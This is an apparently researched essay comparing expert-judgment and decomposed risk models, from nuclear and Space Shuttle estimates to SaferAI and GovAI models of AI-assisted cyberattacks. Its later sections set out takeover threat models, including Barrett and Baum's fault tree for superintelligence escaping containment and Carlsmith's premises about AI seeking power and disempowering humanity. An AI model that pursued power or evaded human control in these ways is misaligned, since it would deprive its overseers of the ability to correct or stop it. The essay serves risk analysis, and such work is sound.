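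The gain is probably real. When Bosse and colleagues resampled their questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of samples. All of the improvement was in calibration, and the model became slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The model also had the advantage of extra research, which came with the sub-questions and was mostly two days fresher. Nobody multiplied the answers to the sub-questions together. The model read them and then gave its own final probability, so the experiment shows the benefit of thinking about the parts before making a direct estimate but doesn't test the arithmetic of a PRA.

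### Branches that nobody misses

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how an incomplete fault tree affects people's estimates (described in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, in *Facts vs. Fears*). Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw the tree with three of the six branches removed. If these students had noticed what was missing, they would have assigned its whole share to "other". The researchers repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

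| Participants | Branches removed | Share due to "other" | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People who saw the full tree gave "other" only 6% to 8%, and their answers are the basis for the share it should have received in the incomplete trees. By that measure, the students who saw the first of these incomplete trees moved about a sixth of the missing share into "other", and mechanics moved about two-fifths. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, although there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't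 adjust fully for what the tree left out.

A modeler can tolerate an error of this size. Suppose she has good frequencies for the listed routes to an accident and asks a panel only what share of accidents the list misses. If the panel answers 21.5%, as the mechanics did, when the true share is 44.1%, she divides her total by 0.785 instead of 0.559 and gets an answer about 29% too low. The pipe-break analysts made the same kind of correction when they divided a panelist's sum by the fraction he thought he had covered. An error of 29% is small compared with the factors of ten or more between nuclear experts' estimates. But every mechanic knows that a starter motor can fail and needed only to remember it. The experiment can't show how far people would underestimate routes they had never encountered.

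Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people who saw an incomplete tree judged a failure to start less likely overall. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, because an event seems more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. A question about core damage may therefore draw a lower estimate on its own than with a list of accident sequences attached. The experiment couldn't show which version of a question gives the more accurate estimate, because it compared groups of people with one another rather than with a count of real breakdowns. Slovic and colleagues also warn that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, so it can seem more likely whatever the evidence. An analyst who asks for the probability of thirty unlikely accident sequences and adds up the answers could therefore overstate the total.

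### Scoring experts with seed questions

Experience and reputation don't guarantee a good estimate. Slovic and colleagues cite a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been one in 128.

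Seed questions let an analyst find out which experts to rely on before using their estimates. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known way of scoring experts' answers, and European and American nuclear regulators used it in the 1990s. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for a set of seed questions, typically about 14. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

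An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that someone whose percentiles were right would do at least as badly by chance. For example, a well-calibrated expert who answers ten seed questions has only about a 1.3% chance of four or more true values falling outside her 90% ranges, so an expert with that record will score close to zero. Anyone can capture the true values by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also measures informativeness, which rewards narrow ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, then uses the weights to combine the experts' whole distributions into one.

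*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 professional panels, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. For one question, experts estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that American inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200, but the average of 48 experts' medians was 533. When the analysts instead combined the experts' distributions, the median of the combined distribution was quite close to 200, with or without weights. A few high guesses can pull up an average of medians, but they have much less effect on the median of a combined distribution. If three equally confident experts gave medians of 100, 200 and 1,300, the average would also be 533, while the median of their combined distribution would be a little above 200.

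Across all panels, the error from averaging the medians was typically 1.46 times the error from combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues also set weights using 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels. If the methods were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about two in ten million. When they shuffled answers at random among each panel's members, the differences between experts became much smaller, so luck alone doesn't explain why some experts score better.

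*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) reports that, by the ordinary mean of the same errors, the averaged medians in these 49 panels missed by 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for combined distributions with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. The 1,472 comes from a few enormous misses, mostly on quantities whose true value was tiny, so the ratio of 1.65 is a better guide to a typical question. The enormous misses still matter, because errors of this kind are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur often enough to keep the average from settling down. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports fat tails across 73 data sets with over 169,000 estimates.

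Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts shouldn't combine experts' point estimates. In his data, adding experts made the average of their point estimates worse, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who is wildly wrong. When experts gave distributions, larger and more diverse panels helped.

This advice is easy to follow for parameters but hard for a direct question about a one-off catastrophe. An expert who estimates how often a pipe breaks can give a distribution for the frequency. But a 10% chance of a catastrophe this century is already a complete distribution for a yes-or-no event, so combining several such answers with equal weights just means averaging the percentages. That average has the weakness Cooke describes, because one very high answer can dominate it, as with the pipe-break estimates. A geometric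 mean would be less sensitive to such an answer, but Cooke's comparisons used ordinary averages and don't show whether a geometric mean would do as well as combining distributions.

### Why catastrophes make poor seeds

Cooke's panels support parameter elicitation by showing that analysts can measure how well experts judge parameters and use the result, although the panels didn't compare direct estimates with decomposed ones. To score a panel on pump failures, an analyst can ask about pumps at a plant whose records the experts haven't seen. Scoring a panel on core damage in the same way would require a set of reactors with different known frequencies of core damage, and no such set exists.

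Yes-or-no questions also reveal less about an expert's calibration than quantities do. Suppose an expert gives a probability of one in 1,000 to each of ten disasters, and the true probability is one in 100. There is a 90% chance that none happens and she looks well calibrated. The analyst would need about 300 independent questions of this kind before an absence of disasters became surprising at the usual 5% level. By contrast, ten quantities with known values are enough to show that an expert's ranges are much too narrow. Bosse and colleagues note that ordinary forecasts also require many outcomes to tell a well-calibrated forecast of 70% from a poorly calibrated one of 60%.

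An analyst could score the experts on other questions from the same field, ones with known answers, and hope that their skill carries over. It is more likely to carry over when both sets of questions ask for the same kind of quantity, as when all of them concern pump failures. A nuclear engineer's score on pump failures is weaker evidence that she can judge the frequency of core damage, because that also requires knowing how the failures combine.

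The lack of known answers also affects how good experts become at judging probabilities. Wright and colleagues argue in their 2009 review that people learn to do this well only if they get regular feedback and pay attention to it. American weather forecasters get feedback every day, and for some kinds of weather they did better than the statistical methods available at the time. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than anyone else, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track. Wright and colleagues conclude that when the outcome is far in the future, an analyst can check only whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another.

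### The Space Shuttle

None of these experiments compared direct expert estimates of a rare disaster's probability with estimates built from parts, then checked both against what happened. For an event as rare as core damage, that check would take too long. The experimenters also supplied the formulas in the almanac problems, so they never tested whether people can work out the right structure themselves. The Space Shuttle comes closer to a real test, because it was a complicated machine whose engineers, managers and risk modelers all estimated the risk of the same disaster, and it failed often enough to give an observed rate. NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one loss in 68 flights.

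Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle as high as about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. NASA went on to lose two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate, which rules out the managers' estimate.

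This evidence concerns who made the estimates as much as how they made them. The managers had a programme to defend, and the engineers knew the hardware. Engineers did not always agree with each other, either. Feynman reports that engineers at the main engine's manufacturer put its chance of failure at one in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at one in 300.

Modelers who worked from components also came much closer to the actual loss rate than the managers did. In 1995 NASA's contractors completed a PRA that gave a median chance of loss of about one in 145 per flight. They already knew about *Challenger*, as did the engineers Feynman interviewed, so only the flights after 1995 test their prediction. One of those roughly 70 flights was lost. If the risk was one in 145 per flight, the chance of at least one loss was a little under 40%. The full record of two losses in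 135 flights is compatible with any constant rate from about one in 560 to one in 19, so we can't tell from it whether the engineers or the modelers were more accurate.

The risk probably wasn't constant. Around the end of the programme, NASA analysts applied their latest model to its whole history and put the risk at about one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones. They knew by then what had destroyed both vehicles. If they were right, the engineers' one in 100 was about ten times too low for the flights up to *Challenger*, and NASA was fairly lucky to lose only one Shuttle in the first 25 flights. With a one in ten risk on each flight, the chance of losing no more than one was 27%.

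One of the best estimates involved hardly any modeling. Feynman describes how a range safety officer, responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets, looked up the record of solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or one in 24. Allowing for design faults that engineers find and fix in a rocket's first few flights, Feynman thought one in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket, and a rate below one in 100 possible with special care. This direct estimate, which depended on a long record of failures in similar rockets, was about as close to the Shuttle's final record as the 1995 model.

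Component models had a different advantage, which was that they could identify hazards, such as loose insulation, that nobody could have found by counting failed rockets. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck published a risk analysis of the tiles that protected the Shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They estimated that tile failure would destroy about one flight in 1,000, and listed insulation breaking off during launch as a possible cause of tile damage. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation from the fuel tank broke a hole in the front edge of *Columbia*'s wing. The foam hit a carbon panel rather than a tile, and the estimate of one in 1,000 may have been too low, but they had identified the right kind of accident.

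## Models of AI-assisted attacks with parameters set by experts

AI catastrophes have no equivalent of the engineering drawings that let analysts break the Space Shuttle down into its parts. Researchers who want to copy the nuclear method have therefore mostly started with computer crime, where people know roughly which steps an attacker must complete and can estimate much of the damage in dollars. The fullest attempt comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks by people who have help from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for both eliciting parameters from experts and simulating the total.

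### How SaferAI built its models

SaferAI's researchers began by combining types of attacker, target and method into scenarios. They ranked attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable states. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by governments.

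Every scenario uses the same formula:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The researchers then split the chance of success into steps, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' objectives into 14 categories. They kept only the steps whose failure would end the attack, and multiplied together the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before. The result resembles an event tree with a single path. They considered mapping every route through a particular network, which would be closer to a fault tree, but rejected this because it would need too many estimates and because data on individual networks are scarce.

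Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 300 and the chance of success to one in five, the damage triples to $300 million. Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among its causes in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which each one grew. Here the extra groups account for log(1.5)/log(3), or 37%, of the increase, and the higher success rate accounts for the other 63%.

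The researchers set a baseline by estimating each parameter as if attackers had no useful help from AI. They used data from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, mostly from the previous two or three years, and had a specialist review each model. The data were weakest for the success rates of individual steps, because attackers rarely publicise failed attempts and victims often don't disclose successful ones.

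The researchers then linked the parameters to AI systems' scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked what the parameter would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. In principle, an analyst can later enter a new system's score to get an estimate of the risk.

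Experts answered these questions for only one scenario, in which an organised criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, with a range for every guess and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered all the questions again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

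To calculate the total, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. This keeps each expert's answers together. The pipe-break analysts did the same by calculating a separate total for each panelist, but the NRC's staff then took a geometric mean of the totals. Murray and colleagues instead used a mixture of the experts' distributions, so one expert with very high estimates can largely determine the mean.

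### What the nine experts estimated

The experts expected more damage from attackers with the best AI of late 2025 than from attackers without AI, and much more from attackers whose AI could solve every task on both benchmarks. They were also less certain about the effects of more capable AI. The mean increase in risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values accounted for much of it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

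The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart the answers can be. Even so, the pattern suggests that the researchers put much of their detail in the wrong place. They divided the chance of success into several steps but asked only one question each about the number of attackers and the number of attempts. In their own analysis of all nine models, the four factors in the formula contribute about equally to the uncertainty. But in eight of those models, a language model estimated the parameters for AI-assisted attacks, and it gave narrower ranges than people did.

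Some answers look like slips. One expert estimated that a parameter would fall to a third of its baseline value once attackers had AI, and another gave the same figure at all five levels of capability. An analyst can spot such answers in a list of parameters, but would probably miss a similar slip in a single estimate of total damage.

The model also ranked the obstacles an attacker faces, which a single overall figure could not have done. Without AI, gaining higher permissions on a victim's computers was a bigger obstacle than spreading between machines, but with the AI of late 2025 the order was reversed. The researchers measured each obstacle by the logarithm of its success rate, so a step that succeeds one time in four counts twice as much as one that succeeds half the time. A defender could use this ranking to decide what to protect, provided the experts were right about the individual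 steps.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, play five different security specialists. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If the language model's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were all 70% lower than the human ones, the human total would be about 37 times as large. In the actual comparison, the human estimates implied increases in risk that could be more than ten times those from the language model.

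The language model's answers even implied that the AI of late 2025 reduces the risk in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states. Its written reasons include AI tools getting in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall in risk comes from how the model expressed its uncertainty. Its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

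Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi* (first posted in February 2026). Fritz was also one of the researchers on SaferAI's cyber models. In the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers between rounds. In a test similar to seed questions, the panels had to predict an AI system's hidden success rate on a security benchmark from the results of other systems. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other systems missed by 12 to 20. The predictions became nearly useless when the researchers hid all the names, which shows that the panels relied on knowing which systems they were judging.

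These are good scores, but they are for predicting benchmark results, and a risk model needs other estimates. A panel that can predict how an AI system does in a hacking exercise may be poor at estimating how many criminal groups will buy access to it. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, the panels were again close to the human experts on probabilities and further away on the numbers of attackers and attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than GPT-5.1 of how much very capable AI would increase those numbers.

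A panel of five characters played by one language model gives much less diverse estimates than the number of characters suggests. In the first round, estimates from different characters on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same character on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel's discussion, the difference between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. An analyst who wants diverse estimates should therefore use several models.

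The study's most useful result came from rewording an unclear question. In its information sheet, SaferAI said that 30% of victims pay the ransom and that the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. It then asked how AI would change the amount paid. Four of the five characters in each panel started from the product, $165,000, instead of from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the panels' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, which would have been much harder with a human panel. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

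A model's agreement with human estimates is only indirect evidence of its accuracy, because nobody has checked the human estimates either. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels answered the same questions about malware and differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel, so it was much further from the other.

### A network of causes

Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want regulators and companies to be able to state the point at which an AI system's risk becomes intolerable as a measurable probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables in which each has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but uses them mainly to multiply values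 along a chain. Jackson and colleagues would include defences as separate variables and revise the probabilities as new evidence arrives. They illustrate the idea with phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files, but don't propose a threshold.

A network is useful when several steps share a cause. Suppose an attacker's AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time with a strong AI and 20% of the time with a weak one. Each step succeeds half the time overall, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The true chance of success is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, or about 21%. SaferAI avoids much of this error by asking about every step at a given benchmark score, but not errors from other shared causes, such as a victim whose security is poor throughout.

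The number of parameters grows quickly in a network. A variable with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities unless the modeler simplifies it. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. A modeler can get around this by adding a copy of each variable for every month or year, but experts would then have to estimate more parameters.

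### GovAI asks both ways

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked the same people to estimate both the parameters and the overall risk. They studied worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, that destroy or lock data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and about $10 billion respectively.

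Their model is much simpler than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the chance that it could launch such a worm within a year by the chance that somebody in it would want to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅),

and multiplying this by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the year's first major attack. Halstead and Righetti ignore later attacks because the first one might lead companies to improve their security, or might inspire imitators.

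Thirteen superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, took part in both waves of the survey. Eight cybersecurity experts joined them in the first wave and four in the second. The respondents considered a hypothetical AI that would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build the most powerful kind of tool for breaking into computers. In the default scenario, anyone could download this AI, and it had no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti combined the respondents' figures for ability and willingness with their own range for damage, and calculated that such an AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack.

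They also asked directly about overall risk. The table gives the median answers for 2026, with baseline probabilities calculated from the increases Halstead and Righetti report.

| Direct question | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with the hypothetical AI | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, with the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
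| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The baseline probabilities fit the record fairly well, since one attack of that size between 2009 and 2025 works out to about 6% a year. The baseline damage figures do not fit the record, because past worms cost roughly $1 billion a year on average. Halstead and Righetti call these direct damage estimates implausible and give them less weight.

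The likely cause is how people estimate tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance to total damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. This alone adds between about $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, which is as much as the historical average or more. Few people can reliably tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, and seventeen years of records aren't enough to show which is right, yet the choice changes the result by billions of dollars.

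The respondents were more consistent about how much AI would change the risk. In both groups, the median answer to each direct question rose by a factor of 3 to 4.5 when respondents assumed the hypothetical AI, although their baseline damage estimates were far above the record. This consistency supports the NRC staff's decision to ask the pipe-break panel for ratios, but it isn't an independent check on GovAI's model, because the same people answered both kinds of question after reading the same briefing.

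The two groups and the authors also reached totals of the same order of magnitude but disagreed about which attackers would cause the damage, which can't be seen from the totals alone. This disagreement matters in practice because respondents thought that safeguards on AI systems would mainly stop less skilled attackers.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group, 46 experts and 22 forecasters, to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how particular AI capabilities would change it. Like GovAI's direct questions, these specified the capability but left respondents to judge everything between it and the disaster.

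### Would it be better to ask for the total damage?

In a 2026 comment on SaferAI's public post about its cyber models, a critic argued that cybersecurity experts would make better estimates if given a full description of an AI system and asked how much damage it would cause. The critic thought that models in nuclear power determine much of the final estimate, whereas SaferAI's mostly multiply opinions. The critic also said they leave out reactions that could change the answer severalfold: profitable attacks attract more attackers, companies that lose money spend more on security, the easiest victims run out, and governments step in.

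In the invented ransomware example, if AI doubles the chance of success and nothing else changes, damage rises from $100 million to $200 million. If criminals also respond by doubling their attempts, damage reaches $400 million. If defenders instead respond by bringing the success rate back down to its original level, damage stays at $100 million. Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay the same because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. In the discussion, SaferAI's researchers agreed that this was perhaps the models' biggest drawback. They could add links between the parameters, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

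The critic is right about the omission, but asking experts for the total doesn't necessarily fix it. One expert may allow for a surge in attacks, another for better defences and a third for neither, and their answers won't show who assumed what. GovAI's results don't clearly support either side. The direct estimates of a large attack's probability were reasonable, but those of expected damage, which is closer to what the critic proposed, were about ten times the historical average. The critic suggested asking for a median, which would be less sensitive to extreme losses but would also reveal little about the rare disasters that regulators worry about most.

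SaferAI's researchers answered that narrow questions are easier. Their experts had told them so, and they cited an elicitation textbook that refers to older studies supporting decomposition. But easier questions don't always get more accurate answers, and the experiments on probabilities gave mixed results. The researchers' better argument is that experts may interpret a broad question in different ways and appear to disagree when they are imagining different events. Narrow questions reduce that risk without removing it, as the ransom question showed. Lorenz and Fritz could find and correct the misunderstanding because the ransom question was written down as a separate step.

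The researchers also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic replied that this was a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree about every part but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organisers chose how to combine the parts, so their calculation hides this disagreement and makes the answer look more certain than it is. This is the critic's strongest point, because SaferAI's experts never had the chance to reject the formula by giving a different total.

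SaferAI's claim that its models show where the risk comes from holds up well, within limits. Regulators and companies need to know which step of an attack to make harder, and they can't learn that from a single figure for total damage. An expert could name the main causes in words, as the critic suggested, but her account would be difficult to compare with a colleague's. However, the models can attribute risk only to factors in their formula, which leaves out changes in defenders' behaviour, however important those are.

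The researchers said that they would like to ask both ways and use the broad answers to calibrate the detailed model, but had so far lacked the experts' time and the money to pay for it. Comparing the two is a good idea because, when an expert's direct estimate differs from the total implied by her parameters, the analyst can show her the gap and ask what the model is missing. NRC staff did half of this when they showed the pipe-break panelists what their ratios added up to. Adjusting the model until it matches the direct estimates would be a mistake, because its total would then add no information to them.

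### Checking the models, and keeping them current

Comparing two sets of opinions still doesn't show which is more accurate, and SaferAI hasn't yet tested its models against records of real attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, treats the lack of such testing as a problem for the whole field. Its writers include people behind both SaferAI's models and the Berkeley proposal, so much of the report criticizes their own work.

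Most current models treat every pair of parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. However, a model with five parameters has ten pairs, and one with ten parameters has 45. Estimating all 45 relationships could introduce more uncertainty than it removes, and they see this as a reason to keep models small.

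A set of scenarios includes only some of the ways that AI could do harm, so workshop participants suggested treating many estimates as lower bounds. Such estimates can still help in choosing between protective measures, but they can't show that a system is safe. Some may not even be lower bounds, because a model that ignores improving defences could overstate the risk from the scenarios it includes.

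The workshop paper suggests validating some parts of a model. For example, researchers could give novices a hacking exercise with and without an AI system, and compare the difference in results with what the experts predicted. They could also check whether the model's parameters keep the same order of importance when the inputs change. A stable ranking shows that the model is consistent, but the model could still be wrong.

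Of the four tests of comparability with nuclear power, these models do best on the records for their parts. Frequent attacks provide some data, although reports of damage vary widely and seldom describe each step. Some links between the parts hold by definition, since an attack fails if a necessary step fails. But no theory or experiment connects a benchmark score to the success rate of real criminals, so experts have to supply that connection. The system isn't bounded either, because attackers and defenders keep changing what they do. People can count the attacks that come to light, but they can't compare them with a known number of attempts, the way the NRC compares precursors with reactor-years.

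Cybersecurity is probably the easiest case to model. Jackson and colleagues say that biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent of the ATT&CK catalogue.

The parameters also go out of date much faster than those for a reactor. The pipe-break panel could assume that plants would keep running much as they had. In May 2024 a leading language model, GPT-4o, solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55%. With SaferAI's method, an analyst can enter a new score without consulting the experts again. But the method can't be used to distinguish an AI system that solves every task from a stronger one. The critic also doubted that benchmark scores are much help in predicting the effects of a system such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. SaferAI's researchers accepted that relying on two benchmarks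 was probably their main limitation, and said they were adding more realistic tests and incident reports.

GovAI's survey became outdated just as quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical level of hacking ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Within months of the last survey responses, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Halstead and Righetti wrote that both forecasts now looked conservative. They did not think AI had met their condition, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

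Language models could update the estimates cheaply each time a new AI system appears. In the ransomware study, however, their estimates of quantities differed most from the human experts' for the most capable AI, where updates would matter most.

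## Attempts to model loss of control of AI

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that are acting against human interests. Nobody has a catalogue of its steps like the one SaferAI used for cyberattacks, so modelers have taken the steps from arguments about what future AI might do. A plant model produces an answer that a pipe specialist couldn't have given alone, because engineers know how pipes, pumps and tanks work together. To do the same, a model of loss of control needs similar knowledge of how its steps work together.

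### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree of the nuclear kind. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people in all respects, which emerges after AI systems have repeatedly improved themselves. Six conditions must all hold:

- such a superintelligence is possible;
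- somebody builds the AI that starts the process;
- people fail to contain it;
- their attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum took this structure from published writing, much of it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They thought estimating the probabilities rigorously would take much more research, so they supplied none, and the tree has no output to check.

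Barrett and Baum also acknowledged that they didn't know parts of the model's structure. One branch covers two groups of safety measures, those that designers build in before launch and those that people take while the AI is improving itself. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether one group would be enough or both are needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group fails 30% of the time, independently of the other. If one group is enough, safety fails only when both fail, which happens 9% of the time. If both are needed, safety fails 51% of the time. Engineers can answer the same question about a reactor's pumps by calculation and testing.

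Several branches, labeled "other", cover designs and failures that no one had described. They keep the diagram formally complete, as "unanticipated" aging did for the pipe-break panel.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022, first released in 2021) gives the best-known estimates. It concerns AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. Carlsmith split the risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. A group of superforecasters estimated the same probabilities in May 2023.

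| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power against people's wishes but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
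| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith supplied both the structure of the model and his own estimates. For the first estimate, he drew on forecasts of AI progress by colleagues and other experts. The others are his own judgments, each supported by a paragraph or more of reasons. He warned that the premises were too imprecise for real forecasting. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the final probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

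In May 2022 he added a note that his overall probability had risen above 10%, without saying which premises had changed. None of them had to change much. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, takes the overall probability from 5% to 10%. No evidence now available could show that 74% is a better figure than 65% for the fourth premise.

Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from the original six. But he had set out to keep his numbers consistent, so the agreement largely reflects that effort. The results are still slightly inconsistent, because the short version drops the requirement for strong incentives. It therefore covers every scenario in the long version and some others, so its probability should be at least as high. The discrepancy is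 trivial, though, and he had said that small differences were noise.

### The same chain with other people's numbers

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a model that keeps most of the structure of Carlsmith's argument. It was built in Analytica, a program for modeling uncertain quantities with diagrams. The modelers took their numbers from AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%, but their answers varied widely. A distribution fitted to them puts about one expert in ten above 17% and one in twenty above 27%. The modelers doubted that anyone could make a credible decision based on a single probability averaged from such answers.

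Some reviewers' results are blank because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question. This problem rarely arises when estimating pipe failures, since an engineer who disagrees with a plant model may still have a view about how often a pipe breaks.

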